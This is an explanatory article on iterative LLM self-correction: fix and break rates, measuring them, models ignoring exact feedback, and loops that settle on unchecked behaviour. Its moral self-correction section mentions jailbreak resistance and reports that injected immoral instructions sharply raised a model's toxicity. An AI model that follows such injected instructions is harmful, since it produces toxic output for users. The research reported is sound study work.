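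The argument holds only if every wrong answer has some chance of being fixed. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each round fixes 60% of the remaining easy errors and none of the hard ones. The overall fix rate falls from 30% in the first round to 17% in the second and 8% in the third, because hard errors make up a growing share of those that remain. A loop that starts at 70% accuracy would level off at 85%, even with a perfect check. GPT-4's repeated attempts at graph coloring may have stalled for the same reason.

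A check can also be too lenient. If the checking program doesn't look for customers' names, the loop breaks nothing, but its fix rate for that fault is zero.

When a loop revises only the answers that a check has flagged, each rate is a product of two others. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) separates them as follows:

- fix rate = share of wrong answers flagged × share of those that the revision repairs
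- break rate = share of right answers flagged × share of those that the revision damages

For instance, suppose a check flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the revision then repairs half of the flagged wrong answers and damages half of the flagged right ones. This gives the example's fix rate of 30% and break rate of 5%. At 95% accuracy, a round with these rates loses 3.25 points. If the check flagged only 1% of right answers, the break rate would be 0.5% and the first round would gain about one point, even though the model is no better at repairing answers. But better detection doesn't help much if the model lacks the information to make the repair. If the check flags an error in a chemical fact the model never learned, the model can only guess again, unless the check also supplies the right value.

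The products don't apply when the model revises everything, because it can fix an error by solving the problem again without noticing the mistake. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10.1% of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed 29.1% when told to verify its work and correct any errors. GPT-3.5 recognized 81.5% and fixed 26.8%.

Zhang tried a different check, using a small program to decide from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, whether to ask for a revision. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when it revised only the answers the program selected. On a causal reasoning test, however, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder 30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory,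 but they show why selective revision should be compared with both never revising and always revising.

### Self-correction without outside help

The best-known negative result on self-correction comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to 200 GSM8K problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. When they used the answer key to have it revise only the wrong answers, the number rose from 191 to 195.

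They published only the totals, but Reitich works out what those imply. In the first experiment, GPT-4 must have broken eight more answers than it fixed. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so it fixed between 0 and 9 wrong answers and broke between 8 and 17 right ones. The fix rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the break rate anywhere from 4.2% to 8.9%. In the second experiment, the answer key prevented any breaks, so GPT-4 must have fixed exactly four of the nine errors.

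The drop therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was unable to fix its mistakes. At 95.5% accuracy, its fix rate would have had to be about 21 times its break rate to keep accuracy from falling, and even fixing all nine errors would not have made up for ten breaks.

The survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which covers papers up to May 2024, found no reliable evidence that models could improve their best first answers on general tasks using only feedback they generated themselves. The exceptions were tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts the model can check separately. Self-correction also worked when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, or had been fine-tuned on large amounts of data. The survey identifies generating feedback as the bottleneck, since models often can't tell whether their answers are right.

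Kamoi and colleagues also identify two ways in which earlier studies made self-correction look better than it was. Some studies guided revision with the correct answers, which are unavailable in real use. Using those answers to decide when to stop sets the break rate to zero. Others compared the revision with a first answer produced from a weak prompt or without tools the model was given later. That lowers A and makes the break-even ratio easier to reach. They add that many studies never compared self-correction with strong alternatives, such as generating several answers and taking the most common one.

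Revision still makes some newer models less accurate. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) measured how often revision fixed wrong answers and how often it broke correct ones, for seven models on two mathematics datasets and a set of multi-step reasoning questions. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and didn't change for o4-mini. All three had break rates below 0.5%. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy.

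That boundary was found for these models and tasks, and the break-even rule helps explain why it is so low. A model that is right 95% of the time and fixes 10% of its errors loses accuracy if its break rate exceeds 0.53%. A less accurate model with the same fix rate could have a much higher break rate without losing accuracy.

Liu and Meng then tried a prompt that told the model to verify its answer before changing it. GPT-4o-mini's break rate fell from 2% to zero, and its loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% break rate can't lower the score by more than two points in a single round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The prompt made little difference to models that already broke very few answers. These results are good evidence that breaks caused the loss, but a gain of 0.2 points hardly justifies the extra computation. Liu and Meng conclude that a prompt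 can prevent damage, but that real gains require a higher fix rate, which probably takes training.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. Self-correction raised the average score of five models on every task, including logic puzzles, hard reasoning and expert-level questions as well as word games. The break-even rule may explain much of the disagreement, because the models' first answers to most of the harder questions were right less than half the time.

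### What changes the rates

Stav and colleagues' counts show how much one model's rates can vary between tasks. These figures are for Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Task | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (SAT) | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (BBEH) | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Expert-level multiple choice (HLE) | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |

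In a SAT puzzle, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, so the model can usually tell when one works and leave it alone. On the expert-level questions, the model changed most of its right answers to wrong ones but still scored slightly higher, because so few answers were right at the start. Many of those initial right answers were probably lucky guesses, and the increase was too small to rule out chance.

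The rates also depend on the mix of cases within a task. Reitich used rates measured on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity to predict accuracy on new ones. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, the predictions were off by 0.8 points on average. For sets with only one level, the average error grew to 7.1 points, and measuring the rates separately for each level cut it to 3.8. If the complaints assistant starts receiving more letters about injuries, rates measured on last year's letters may no longer apply.

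Changing the prompt usually moves both rates in the same direction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, gave Llama 3 8B three different prompts for revising its answers to BoolQ questions, of which it had 62.3% right. The last three columns apply the two-rate model to their measurements:

| Prompt | Fix rate | Break rate | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
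| Ask the question again | 29.8% | 14.0% | 64.8% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| Encourage confidence in right answers | 8.9% | 3.9% | 63.2% | 65.9% | 69.5% |
| Ask for errors | 62.3% | 45.4% | 57.5% | 57.8% | 57.8% |

Asking for errors more than doubled the fix rate but broke so many correct answers that accuracy fell. Encouraging confidence gives the highest limit on accuracy, but the loop approaches that limit so slowly that it would overtake the plain repeated question only in round 12. Yang and colleagues later suggested choosing the prompt with the highest limit. That makes sense for a long loop, but for a short one it is better to compare accuracy after the planned number of rounds.

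The rates in the "ask for errors" row also add up to more than 1, so the factor 1 − b − c is negative and accuracy alternates above and below its limit. On yes-or-no questions, a model that finds fault too readily can end up just switching its answer.

Better checking can fix more wrong answers without breaking more right ones. *BiVerify* (2026) compares three methods of verifying mathematical answers on the same 543 right and 647 wrong answers. BiVerify fixed 40.3% of the wrong answers, while the other two methods fixed 9.4% and 12.2%. All three broke about 4% of the right ones. The method in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) fixed 38.5% of wrong answers with the recent model GPT-5.6 Luna, while four alternatives fixed between 3.8% and 13.1%.

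The other material in a prompt can matter as much as the instruction. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own Python programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the prompt also included material that Mistral had written to help with the task, Llama broke 100. The experiment included no failing programs, so it doesn't show whether the extra material would also have produced more fixes. But the result is a reason not to assume that adding context to a correction is harmless.

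Finally, the rates may depend on what happened in earlier rounds. The two-rate model treats all wrong answers alike, whether the last revision made them wrong or three revisions have failed to fix them. Reitich tested this assumption by following answers through two successive revisions by different models. If history made no difference, multiplying the transition rates for the two steps would give the rates for the whole process. The predicted and observed rates were close on average, but for some types of problem they differed by as much as 13 percentage points.

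Li's data suggest a similar problem for strong models. DeepSeek fixed 16.7% of its errors in a single attempt. At that rate three rounds would fix 42%, but three rounds of checking and solving again fixed only 20%, with hardly any progress after the first round. This evidence is weak because the two procedures used different prompts and there were only 30 errors, but the result is what one would expect if most of the remaining errors were hard.

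### Estimating the rates from a paired log

To measure both rates, someone has to judge the same cases before and after the round, by the same rule. Suppose the manager does this for 400 complaint summaries:

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 285 | 15 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 70 |

The revision fixed 30 of the 100 wrong answers, a fix rate of 30%, and broke 15 of the 300 right ones, a break rate of 5%. Accuracy rose from 75% to 78.75%. The totals alone would show only 15 more right answers, which could also have come from 15 fixes and no breaks.

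With samples of this size, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 22% to 40% for the fix rate and from 3% to 8% for the break rate. The estimated gain is 3.75 points, but the true gain could plausibly be between 0.5 and 7, and the limit could be between about 77% and 91%. The manager has reasonable evidence that one round helps at 75% accuracy, but can't tell whether it would still help at 85%.

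Only wrong answers help measure the fix rate, and strong models produce few of them. DeepSeek got 30 of 500 problems wrong, and the interval around its 16.7% fix rate runs from 6% to 35%. Measuring a fix rate near 30% to within 5 points takes about 320 wrong answers, which means collecting roughly 1,300 cases at 75% accuracy and 6,500 at 95%. Measuring a break rate near 5% to within 2 points takes only about 460 right answers. If revision is expensive, the manager can judge a large set of first drafts, then revise all the wrong ones and only a random sample of the right ones. The manager can then combine the two rates using the accuracy of the full set.

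Deciding whether a round helps can take fewer cases than measuring both rates precisely. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, compares the number of fixes with the number of breaks and asks how often coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven. The table gives the approximate number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level:

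| Starting accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | Change in accuracy | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 5% | +5.5 points | 320 |
| 75% | 30% | 5% | +3.75 points | 630 |
| 95% | 30% | 5% | −3.25 points | 460 |
| 95% | 20% | 0.5% | +0.5 points | 4,200 |

A few hundred cases are enough to expose a harmful loop, but confirming a small gain for a strong model takes thousands. Finding no breaks in a small sample can also be misleading. It takes about 600 right answers, all still right after revision, to be 95% confident that the break rate is below 0.5%.

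The log should include the model, the prompt and everything else the model was shown, since a change in any of them can change the rates. Anyone who plans to run several rounds should measure the later ones too, because the fix rate may fall once the easy errors are gone.

The log should also record whether the grader could read each answer, because automatic graders usually count an unreadable answer as wrong. If a model reaches the correct answer in the first round but runs out of space before stating it, then states it in the second round, the log shows a fix even though the model has corrected nothing. If the model states the correct answer in the first round but runs out of space in the second, the log shows a break.

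In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) tested small and medium-sized models and separated the effect of changes in the answers themselves from the effect of changes in whether the grader could read them. In the 12 combinations of model and task with a substantial share of unreadable answers, changes in readability generally affected accuracy more. In a smaller test of two much larger models, apparent effects reached 27.5 points, but revision produced no net change among cases where the grader could read the answer both before and after revision.

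## Checking whether the model acts on correct feedback

When a round of revision fixes too little, either the correction was poor or the model made poor use of a good one. A log of fixes and breaks doesn't show which happened. If the kettle summary is still 75 words long after a round, the manager may have written only "tighten this up", or the program may have stated the exact limit and the assistant ignored it. Better corrections would help only in the first case.

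An experiment can test whether the model acts on correct feedback by ruling out faulty feedback. It needs a corrector that is always right and reports every remaining fault, and the final grading must use the same rules as the corrector. If the task is possible, any failures that persist then come from the model.

### Nineteen models with a perfect corrector

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, the study by Jiang and colleagues, is built this way. The loop stops at the first draft that meets all the requirements, or after eight revisions. The researchers used 480 cases of each of three kinds:

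- Exact-length tasks set a word count between 10 and 500 and list three to five words or phrases that the text must contain. The report gives the current count, the target, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing phrases.
- Lexical tasks require certain words to appear, to occupy certain positions or to end certain sentences.
- Compositional tasks set the number of sentences, and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

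The exact-length targets came from texts that people had written, and every other case came with a human-written text that passed, so no task was impossible. The table gives the percentage of cases that passed for nine of the 19 models:

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, within eight revisions | Lexical | Compositional | Mean of the three final rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
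| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 29.6 | 34.2 | 74.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

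The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, nearly always succeed on these tasks when given exact feedback. Many smaller models fail more often than they succeed, and the 12 that the researchers ran on their own machines succeeded 39.3% of the time on average. But size doesn't reliably predict success, since Llama 3.1 8B did much better than Qwen3 32B.

The strong models reached their exact-length scores through revision. GPT-5.6 Sol hit the target in 5.2% of its first drafts, but it had succeeded in 63.0% of cases after two revisions and 96.0% after four. On lexical tasks, most models gained little after the first few rounds. The researchers continued 144 of the failed runs up to revision 32. Only 12 succeeded, ten of them from Llama 3.1 8B, and 19 filled the model's context window.

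To test whether some models revised poorly only because they started with worse drafts, Jiang and colleagues had pairs of models revise identical drafts for 240 exact-length cases. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 76% to 85% of them, depending on which model had written the drafts, while Qwen3 14B, Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B succeeded on 8% to 34%. Llama did slightly better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

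Some of the failures may reflect how the researchers ran the models. They turned off the "thinking" mode of the local models that had one, so the Qwen3 scores don't measure what those models could do with thinking turned on. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B its prompts as plain text instead of in its own chat format, its exact-length score fell from 79.0% to 47.7%. If a model ignores corrections, it makes sense to check the prompt format before replacing the model.

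### Comparing the requested change with the actual one

Exact-length tasks make it possible to measure how a model responds to a correction. If a draft has W words and the target is N, the requested change is c = N − W. If the model actually changes the length by a words, the new draft differs from the target by a − c. Suppose the kettle summary has 75 words and must have exactly 55, so that c is −20:

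| What the assistant does | New length | Remaining error | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 20 words | 55 | None | Exact correction |
| Removes 12 words | 63 | 8 too many | Under-correction |
| Removes 30 words | 45 | 10 too few | Over-correction |
| Leaves the length alone | 75 | 20 too many | No action |

If a model always made a fixed fraction k of the requested change, each round would multiply the error by 1 − k. At k = 0.6, the error would shrink to 40% of its size each round. At k = 1.5, it would halve and change sign each round, and at k = 2, the summary would alternate between 20 words too many and 20 too few. Real models aren't this regular. A model might respond well to a request to cut 50 words but ignore a request to cut two, and so get close to the target without ever reaching it.

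Jiang and colleagues measured these responses in ten models. They kept each draft fixed and changed only the target and the report, asking for additions and deletions of 1 to 50 words. A model's response curve shows the median change it actually made for each requested change. They fitted the curves on 24 texts, and the patterns appeared again in 48 others.

Training models to follow instructions affected them differently. The share of edits in the right direction rose from 30.7% to 90.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 39.1% to 47.4% for Qwen3 8B. After this training, Qwen3 8B's edits increased the error much less often, but the share that left the word count unchanged grew from 35.9% to 49.8%. Qwen3 32B could cut too many words when told to cut and add too few when told to add. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged for requests ranging from cutting 10 words to adding 20.

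Gemma 2 9B's median edits were fairly close to the requests in both directions, yet it finished only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks. An approximately correct edit still fails these tasks, because the draft must hit the exact length and keep the required phrases. The curves also predict real runs poorly. Using each model's own curve instead of a shared one reduced the average prediction error only from 17.5 words to 15.5. For six of the nine models tested, predicting no change was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

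A model may encode a correction internally without acting on it properly. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity just before the models began to revise. For the instruction-trained Qwen3 8B, the classifier correctly identified whether the draft was too long or too short 88.0% of the time, far more often than the model edited in the right direction. This suggests that some failures occur after the model has processed the feedback, though it doesn't prove that the model uses the information when it writes.

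### Repeated drafts and deleted history

Most failed runs returned at some point to a draft that the program had already rejected, word for word:

| How the failed run went | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended with three identical drafts | 55.4% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Ended in a cycle of two to four drafts | 13.6% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Repeated a draft in some other way | 15.8% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
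| Never repeated a draft | 15.2% | 21.3% | 9.8% |
| Number of failed runs | 5,272 | 4,805 | 2,093 |

Runs with more repetition are less likely to succeed later. Jiang and colleagues took exact-length runs that had not succeeded after four revisions and compared those with different amounts of repetition, adjusting for the model, the current error and other features of the run. The odds of success in the next four revisions were about 5% as high for a run with nothing but repetition as for a run with none. If the run with no repetition had an even chance of success, the other would have a chance of about 4.5%. This doesn't show that repetition causes failure, since both could result from a model that can't carry out the correction.

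A model might stay stuck because it copies old drafts from earlier in the conversation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar effect in small models that operate software tools. Adding a failed command and its error message to the conversation made all six models more likely to write that command again. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they repeated the failed command exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the command's text in the conversation, whatever the error message said.

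Jiang and colleagues tested the influence of history by deleting it. They took exact-length runs in which the model had just repeated a draft and continued each one twice. One continuation kept the whole conversation, and the other kept only the task, the current draft and the current report:

| Model and number of runs | Effect of deletion on the chance that the next draft is new | Final success with full history | Final success after deletion |
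|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (83) | +42.2 points | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| GLM-4 9B (120) | +49.2 points | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Deletion helped the models stop repeating themselves far more than it helped them succeed. Llama succeeded in nine more runs, a gain of borderline statistical significance. In a smaller test on lexical and compositional tasks, GLM produced a new draft 10.0% of the time with the full history, 51.7% with only the last draft and report, and 66.7% with no history. Its final success rate never exceeded 5.0%.

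Deleting the history can also make repetition worse. Across 868 runs by three other models on lexical and compositional tasks, its effect on the chance of a new draft ranged from −60.6 to +36.0 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. One reason is that when the first revision is identical to the first draft, deleting the history recreates the prompt that just failed, and the model usually gives the same reply. When the researchers excluded these cases, deletion made new drafts more likely in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, though some of the groups were small. Clearing the conversation is therefore easy to try once a run starts repeating itself, but it is most likely to help if the new prompt differs from the one that failed.

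### Resistance to feedback on reasoning and knowledge

Word counts are an unusual target, and models might respond better to feedback about the substance of an answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study by a different group, tested this on nine sets of questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge. One model answered each question. If the answer was wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake and the first model tried again, up to ten times. GPT-4.1 mini could see the correct answer, the earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a worked solution, but a filter removed the final answer from its feedback.

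The answering models were three versions of Llama and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Because they revised only wrong answers, accuracy could only rise. It usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then slowed and leveled off below the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback properly. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below that level. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%.

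The failures on multiple-choice questions are striking because the models hardly needed the explanations to find the right answer. With four options, a model that never repeated a rejected choice would be right by its fourth attempt, but the models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

To find out why errors persisted, *Feedback Friction* used another model, o4-mini, to classify the questions that the two Claude models never got right. Depending on the Claude model and the task, o4-mini attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to resistance, meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the Claude model didn't use it. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

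Some of this resistance may still be reasonable. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 4 Scout answers that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution, citing Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. The feedback hints that another cereal came first but doesn't name it or give evidence, and the model answers "wheat" again. The model failed to follow the feedback, but it had a sensible reason for its answer and no evidence that the corrector had seen the answer key.

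The researchers tested several explanations:

- *Confidence.* They asked a model for 50 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. When nearly all the answers agreed, feedback brought almost no improvement. When they varied widely, feedback fixed roughly 40% to 80% of the errors. An early version of the paper listed overconfidence among the causes it had ruled out, but the published abstract says that confidence measured in this way does predict resistance.
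- *Familiarity.* Models might resist corrections about well-known subjects. The popularity of a subject on Wikipedia showed no consistent relationship with accuracy before or after feedback.
- *Complexity.* Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, so harder problems didn't necessarily produce more resistance.
- *Unusually difficult questions.* The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them never got right, only two defeated all three.

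The link with confidence explains less than it seems to, because the models had already seen the feedback when they gave the 50 answers. A model that repeated its wrong answer nearly every time was already resisting the feedback. Asking the models directly didn't help either, since they claimed to understand the feedback more than 95% of the time and said about as often that they would update their beliefs. In one geometry problem, Llama 4 Scout correctly explained why the region it had described was the wrong shape, then described the same region again and gave the same wrong answer.

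The team also tried two remedies on Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Making the model's choice of words more random in each round produced more varied answers but barely improved accuracy. The second remedy, which worked better, was to generate 25 answers, discard any that had already proved wrong and pick one of the rest at random. Accuracy still fell short of the target, and this method only makes the model less likely to repeat a wrong answer, not better at using an explanation.

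### What changes with the task and the model

The two experiments had no models in common and tested different abilities. A model told to remove 20 words has nearly everything it needs, while a model given an explanation of a mathematical error must still work out the answer. In one task from *Feedback Friction*, multiplication in base 16, the feedback showed the intermediate products and hid only the final sum, yet no model exceeded 20% accuracy. The models may have accepted the correction but been unable to do the addition. The near-perfect scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on text constraints therefore don't show how well these models would use feedback on hard reasoning problems.

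Models have become better at following exact corrections. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove up to three specified words from a sentence. Only the largest GPT-3 models, with 175 billion parameters, did this correctly more than a negligible share of the time.

Progress on harder tasks is less complete. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models with several turns of feedback from a teacher that knew the solution. The larger Gemini models tended to do better than the smaller ones, but all four still left many problems unsolved.

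*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without feedback. On its more natural examples, a large model resolved 70% of the issues without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. The small model gained more but still left nearly half of the issues unresolved after being told about them.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) tests 13 open-weight models and separates the gains from feedback from the gains from simply trying again. Models improved only a little more with their own feedback than when they revised without guidance, but feedback from the best outside teachers helped much more. The models' ability to act on feedback was a central bottleneck.

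Sometimes, though, the model fails to improve because the corrector's feedback is poor. In *Seq@K* (2026), models helped by critics that hadn't seen the grading criteria met about as many criteria as they did with independent retries. Critics that had seen the criteria helped much more, so the models could use good feedback when they got it. What counts as good feedback also depends on the task. When told only that its code had failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher on two programming tests than it did with five independent attempts, because it could often work out why.

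### A test to run before blaming the corrector

Someone whose loop is failing can run a small version of these experiments. Suppose the manager collects 40 complaint summaries that the assistant failed to fix. She first writes an acceptable version of a few of them herself, to make sure that the requirements don't conflict. The assistant then gets the same number of attempts at each summary under three conditions:

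1. It starts again from the original task each time, with no feedback.
2. It revises the failed summary using the usual corrections.
3. It revises the same failed summary using exact corrections, which list every unmet requirement and the change needed, but don't include a finished summary to copy.

The manager judges all the results by the same rules, without looking at which condition produced them. These invented results show how to read the comparison:

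| Fixed by fresh attempts | Fixed with usual corrections | Fixed with exact corrections | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 34 of 40 | The usual corrections are poor |
| 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 9 of 40 | The assistant can't use even good corrections |
| 6 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 34 of 40 | Both are working, and the loop may just need more rounds |
| 32 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 34 of 40 | Retrying is enough, and the corrections add little |

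If the second row is the closest match, the manager can give the same drafts and exact corrections to another model. If that model succeeds, the first model is the problem. Before replacing the first model, she can check that the prompts use its chat format, turn on its thinking mode if it has one, and start a new conversation with the current draft and the full list of requirements. Without the full list, the new conversation would omit any rule that appeared only in an earlier correction.

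## Telling a behavior that is right from one that has merely stopped changing

A learner that acts on every correction can still end up with the wrong behavior, because the loop can settle on any behavior the corrector accepts. A stable result therefore shows that the learner and the corrector agree, but it shows that the learner has reached the target only if the corrector would have objected to every other behavior. Stable accuracy doesn't show that the learner has reached the target either, since accuracy in the two-rate model can level off well below 100%.

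Suppose the program that corrects the ten-rule assistant now checks eight of the rules accurately but never looks at rule 3 (the customer's name) or rule 7 (the safety hazard in the first sentence). Once the eight checked rules are right, four behaviors look finished:

| Includes the customer's name | Opens with the hazard | Program's response | Matches the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No complaint | Yes |
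| No | No | No complaint | No |
| Yes | Yes | No complaint | No |
| Yes | No | No complaint | No |

If the assistant changes only what the program flags, it will handle the two unchecked rules the same way it did at the start. More rounds don't help, because the program's reports don't cover either rule. More rounds can also do harm, since the assistant may cut the sentence about the scalding in response to repeated requests for a shorter summary.

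Each additional unchecked rule doubles the number of behaviors that look finished. A corrector with a fixed misunderstanding, like the manager who thought summaries should include customers' names, would even object to the intended behavior.

### Abstracts that settle within a few rounds

When a model keeps revising its own text without outside feedback, it settles on a version that it no longer changes. This can happen quickly, as Wu and colleagues found in a study of 50 research abstracts. They measured how much GPT-5.5 changed the text in each revision by edit distance, the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version. The 2% limit in their definition of an approximate fixed point applies to this distance.

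At the default temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are), the average edit distance closely followed the curve

Δ_t ≈ 0.0585 · e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

where t is 0 for the first revision. On this curve the first revision changes about 6.5% of the text, the second 3.0% and the third 1.6%. Each round removes about 60% of what remains above a floor of 0.7%. The floor belongs to the fitted curve and is not a lower limit on the edits themselves, which averaged 0.55% in the tenth round.

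| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds to an approximate fixed point | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| Abstracts that reached an exact fixed point | 94% | 100% |
| Average rounds to an exact fixed point | 4.66 | 2.60 |
| Abstracts that the tenth round left unchanged | 56% | 92% |

The last row shows that an abstract can stay exactly the same for a round and then change again. At the default temperature, 47 abstracts went through at least one round unchanged, but only 28 went through the tenth unchanged, so at least 19 had started changing again.

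The prompt also made the abstracts more likely to stop changing, because it included instructions for GPT-5.5 to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. A model that follows those instructions stops editing when it identifies nothing to improve, even if a careful reader would still find faults.

The evidence on quality comes from ten of the abstracts revised at temperature 0, which Gemini 3.5 Flash scored from 1 to 5:

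| Version | Clarity | Conciseness | Scientific style | Technical fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| After round 1 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| After round 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Gemini would be very unlikely to choose the final version all ten times if it had no preference, although with only ten samples, its true rate of choosing that version could be as low as 69%. The scores show that a model from another company rated the revisions highly and found no lost meaning, but not whether the researchers who wrote the abstracts would agree. Every final version received a perfect score, so the scores can't reflect any remaining faults. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have its own preferences and that human experts would provide stronger evidence.

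### Code that settles from good and bad starting points

If a loop settles only when it starts from good material, settling might be a sign of quality. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, found that it also settles from bad material. They asked GPT-5.1 to make 230 Java files more readable, five times in a row. Each file came in three versions: the original, one with meaningless names and comments, and one with no comments. The table gives the share of lines that each round left unchanged:

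| Starting version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 76% | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| Meaningless names and comments | 31% | 65% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| No comments | 44% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 89% |

All three versions ended with about 73 lines of code and six methods per file, up from fewer than 60 lines and about three methods. The result seems to depend heavily on what GPT-5.1 treats as readable, and less on the quality of the original code.

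The three versions remained different, however. Revision made the original and the version without comments less alike, lowering the similarity score for their differing lines from 0.98 to about 0.87. The scores for the other two pairs rose only slightly, from 0.85 to about 0.87.

The stable code also lacked most of the original files' inline comments, which GPT-5.1 had removed. If a comment explained why someone fixed a bug in a particular way and the code doesn't show the reason, the model can't recover that explanation. Among the 154 files with usable tests, the share of tests passed fell by less than one percentage point in each round. The failures typically involved unusual cases such as empty input. Peitek and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether people found the results more readable.

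Whether the code settled also depended on the prompt. When the prompt emphasized the naming of variables and methods, renaming affected about 20% of the lines in the original files per round and continued through the fifth round, compared with 5% of lines per round under the general prompt.

### Moral self-correction: better or only steadier?

There is better evidence of improvement in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers repeatedly gave models general instructions, such as to avoid stereotypes, without pointing out any particular fault. They used six tasks:

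- answering questions without social bias
- making text less toxic
- resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training
- writing sentences that combine everyday concepts
- answering questions about images
- locating objects in images

The detoxification and sentence-writing tasks ran for ten rounds and the others for five. Performance rose above the uncorrected baseline and then leveled off, usually after one round on multiple-choice tasks and about six on detoxification.

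According to Liu and colleagues, the leveling off happens because the instruction activates a moral concept inside the model, the concept reduces the model's uncertainty, and a less uncertain model varies its answers less. To measure the concept, they trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic text and compared what the classifier had learned with the internal activity of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured uncertainty by how much Zephyr's answers varied in meaning or, for multiple-choice questions, by the probabilities it gave to the options. Over the rounds, the concept's activation settled and uncertainty fell.

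They also used the change in the concept between two rounds to predict whether uncertainty had risen or fallen, and were right 83% of the time. This is weaker support than it appears, because uncertainty usually fell, so always predicting a fall might also have worked well. A successful prediction also doesn't show that the concept caused the change in uncertainty.

The task scores show that behavior improved, but the internal measurements mostly show that it became steadier. When Liu and colleagues gave Zephyr immoral instructions in every round, the concept also settled, but at a more toxic level than with no self-correction instructions. When they inserted immoral instructions into rounds 2, 5 and 8 of an otherwise moral run, the toxicity measure jumped immediately. The same mechanism can therefore stabilize good or bad behavior, depending on the instruction, and earlier moral rounds offer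 little protection against a later immoral one.

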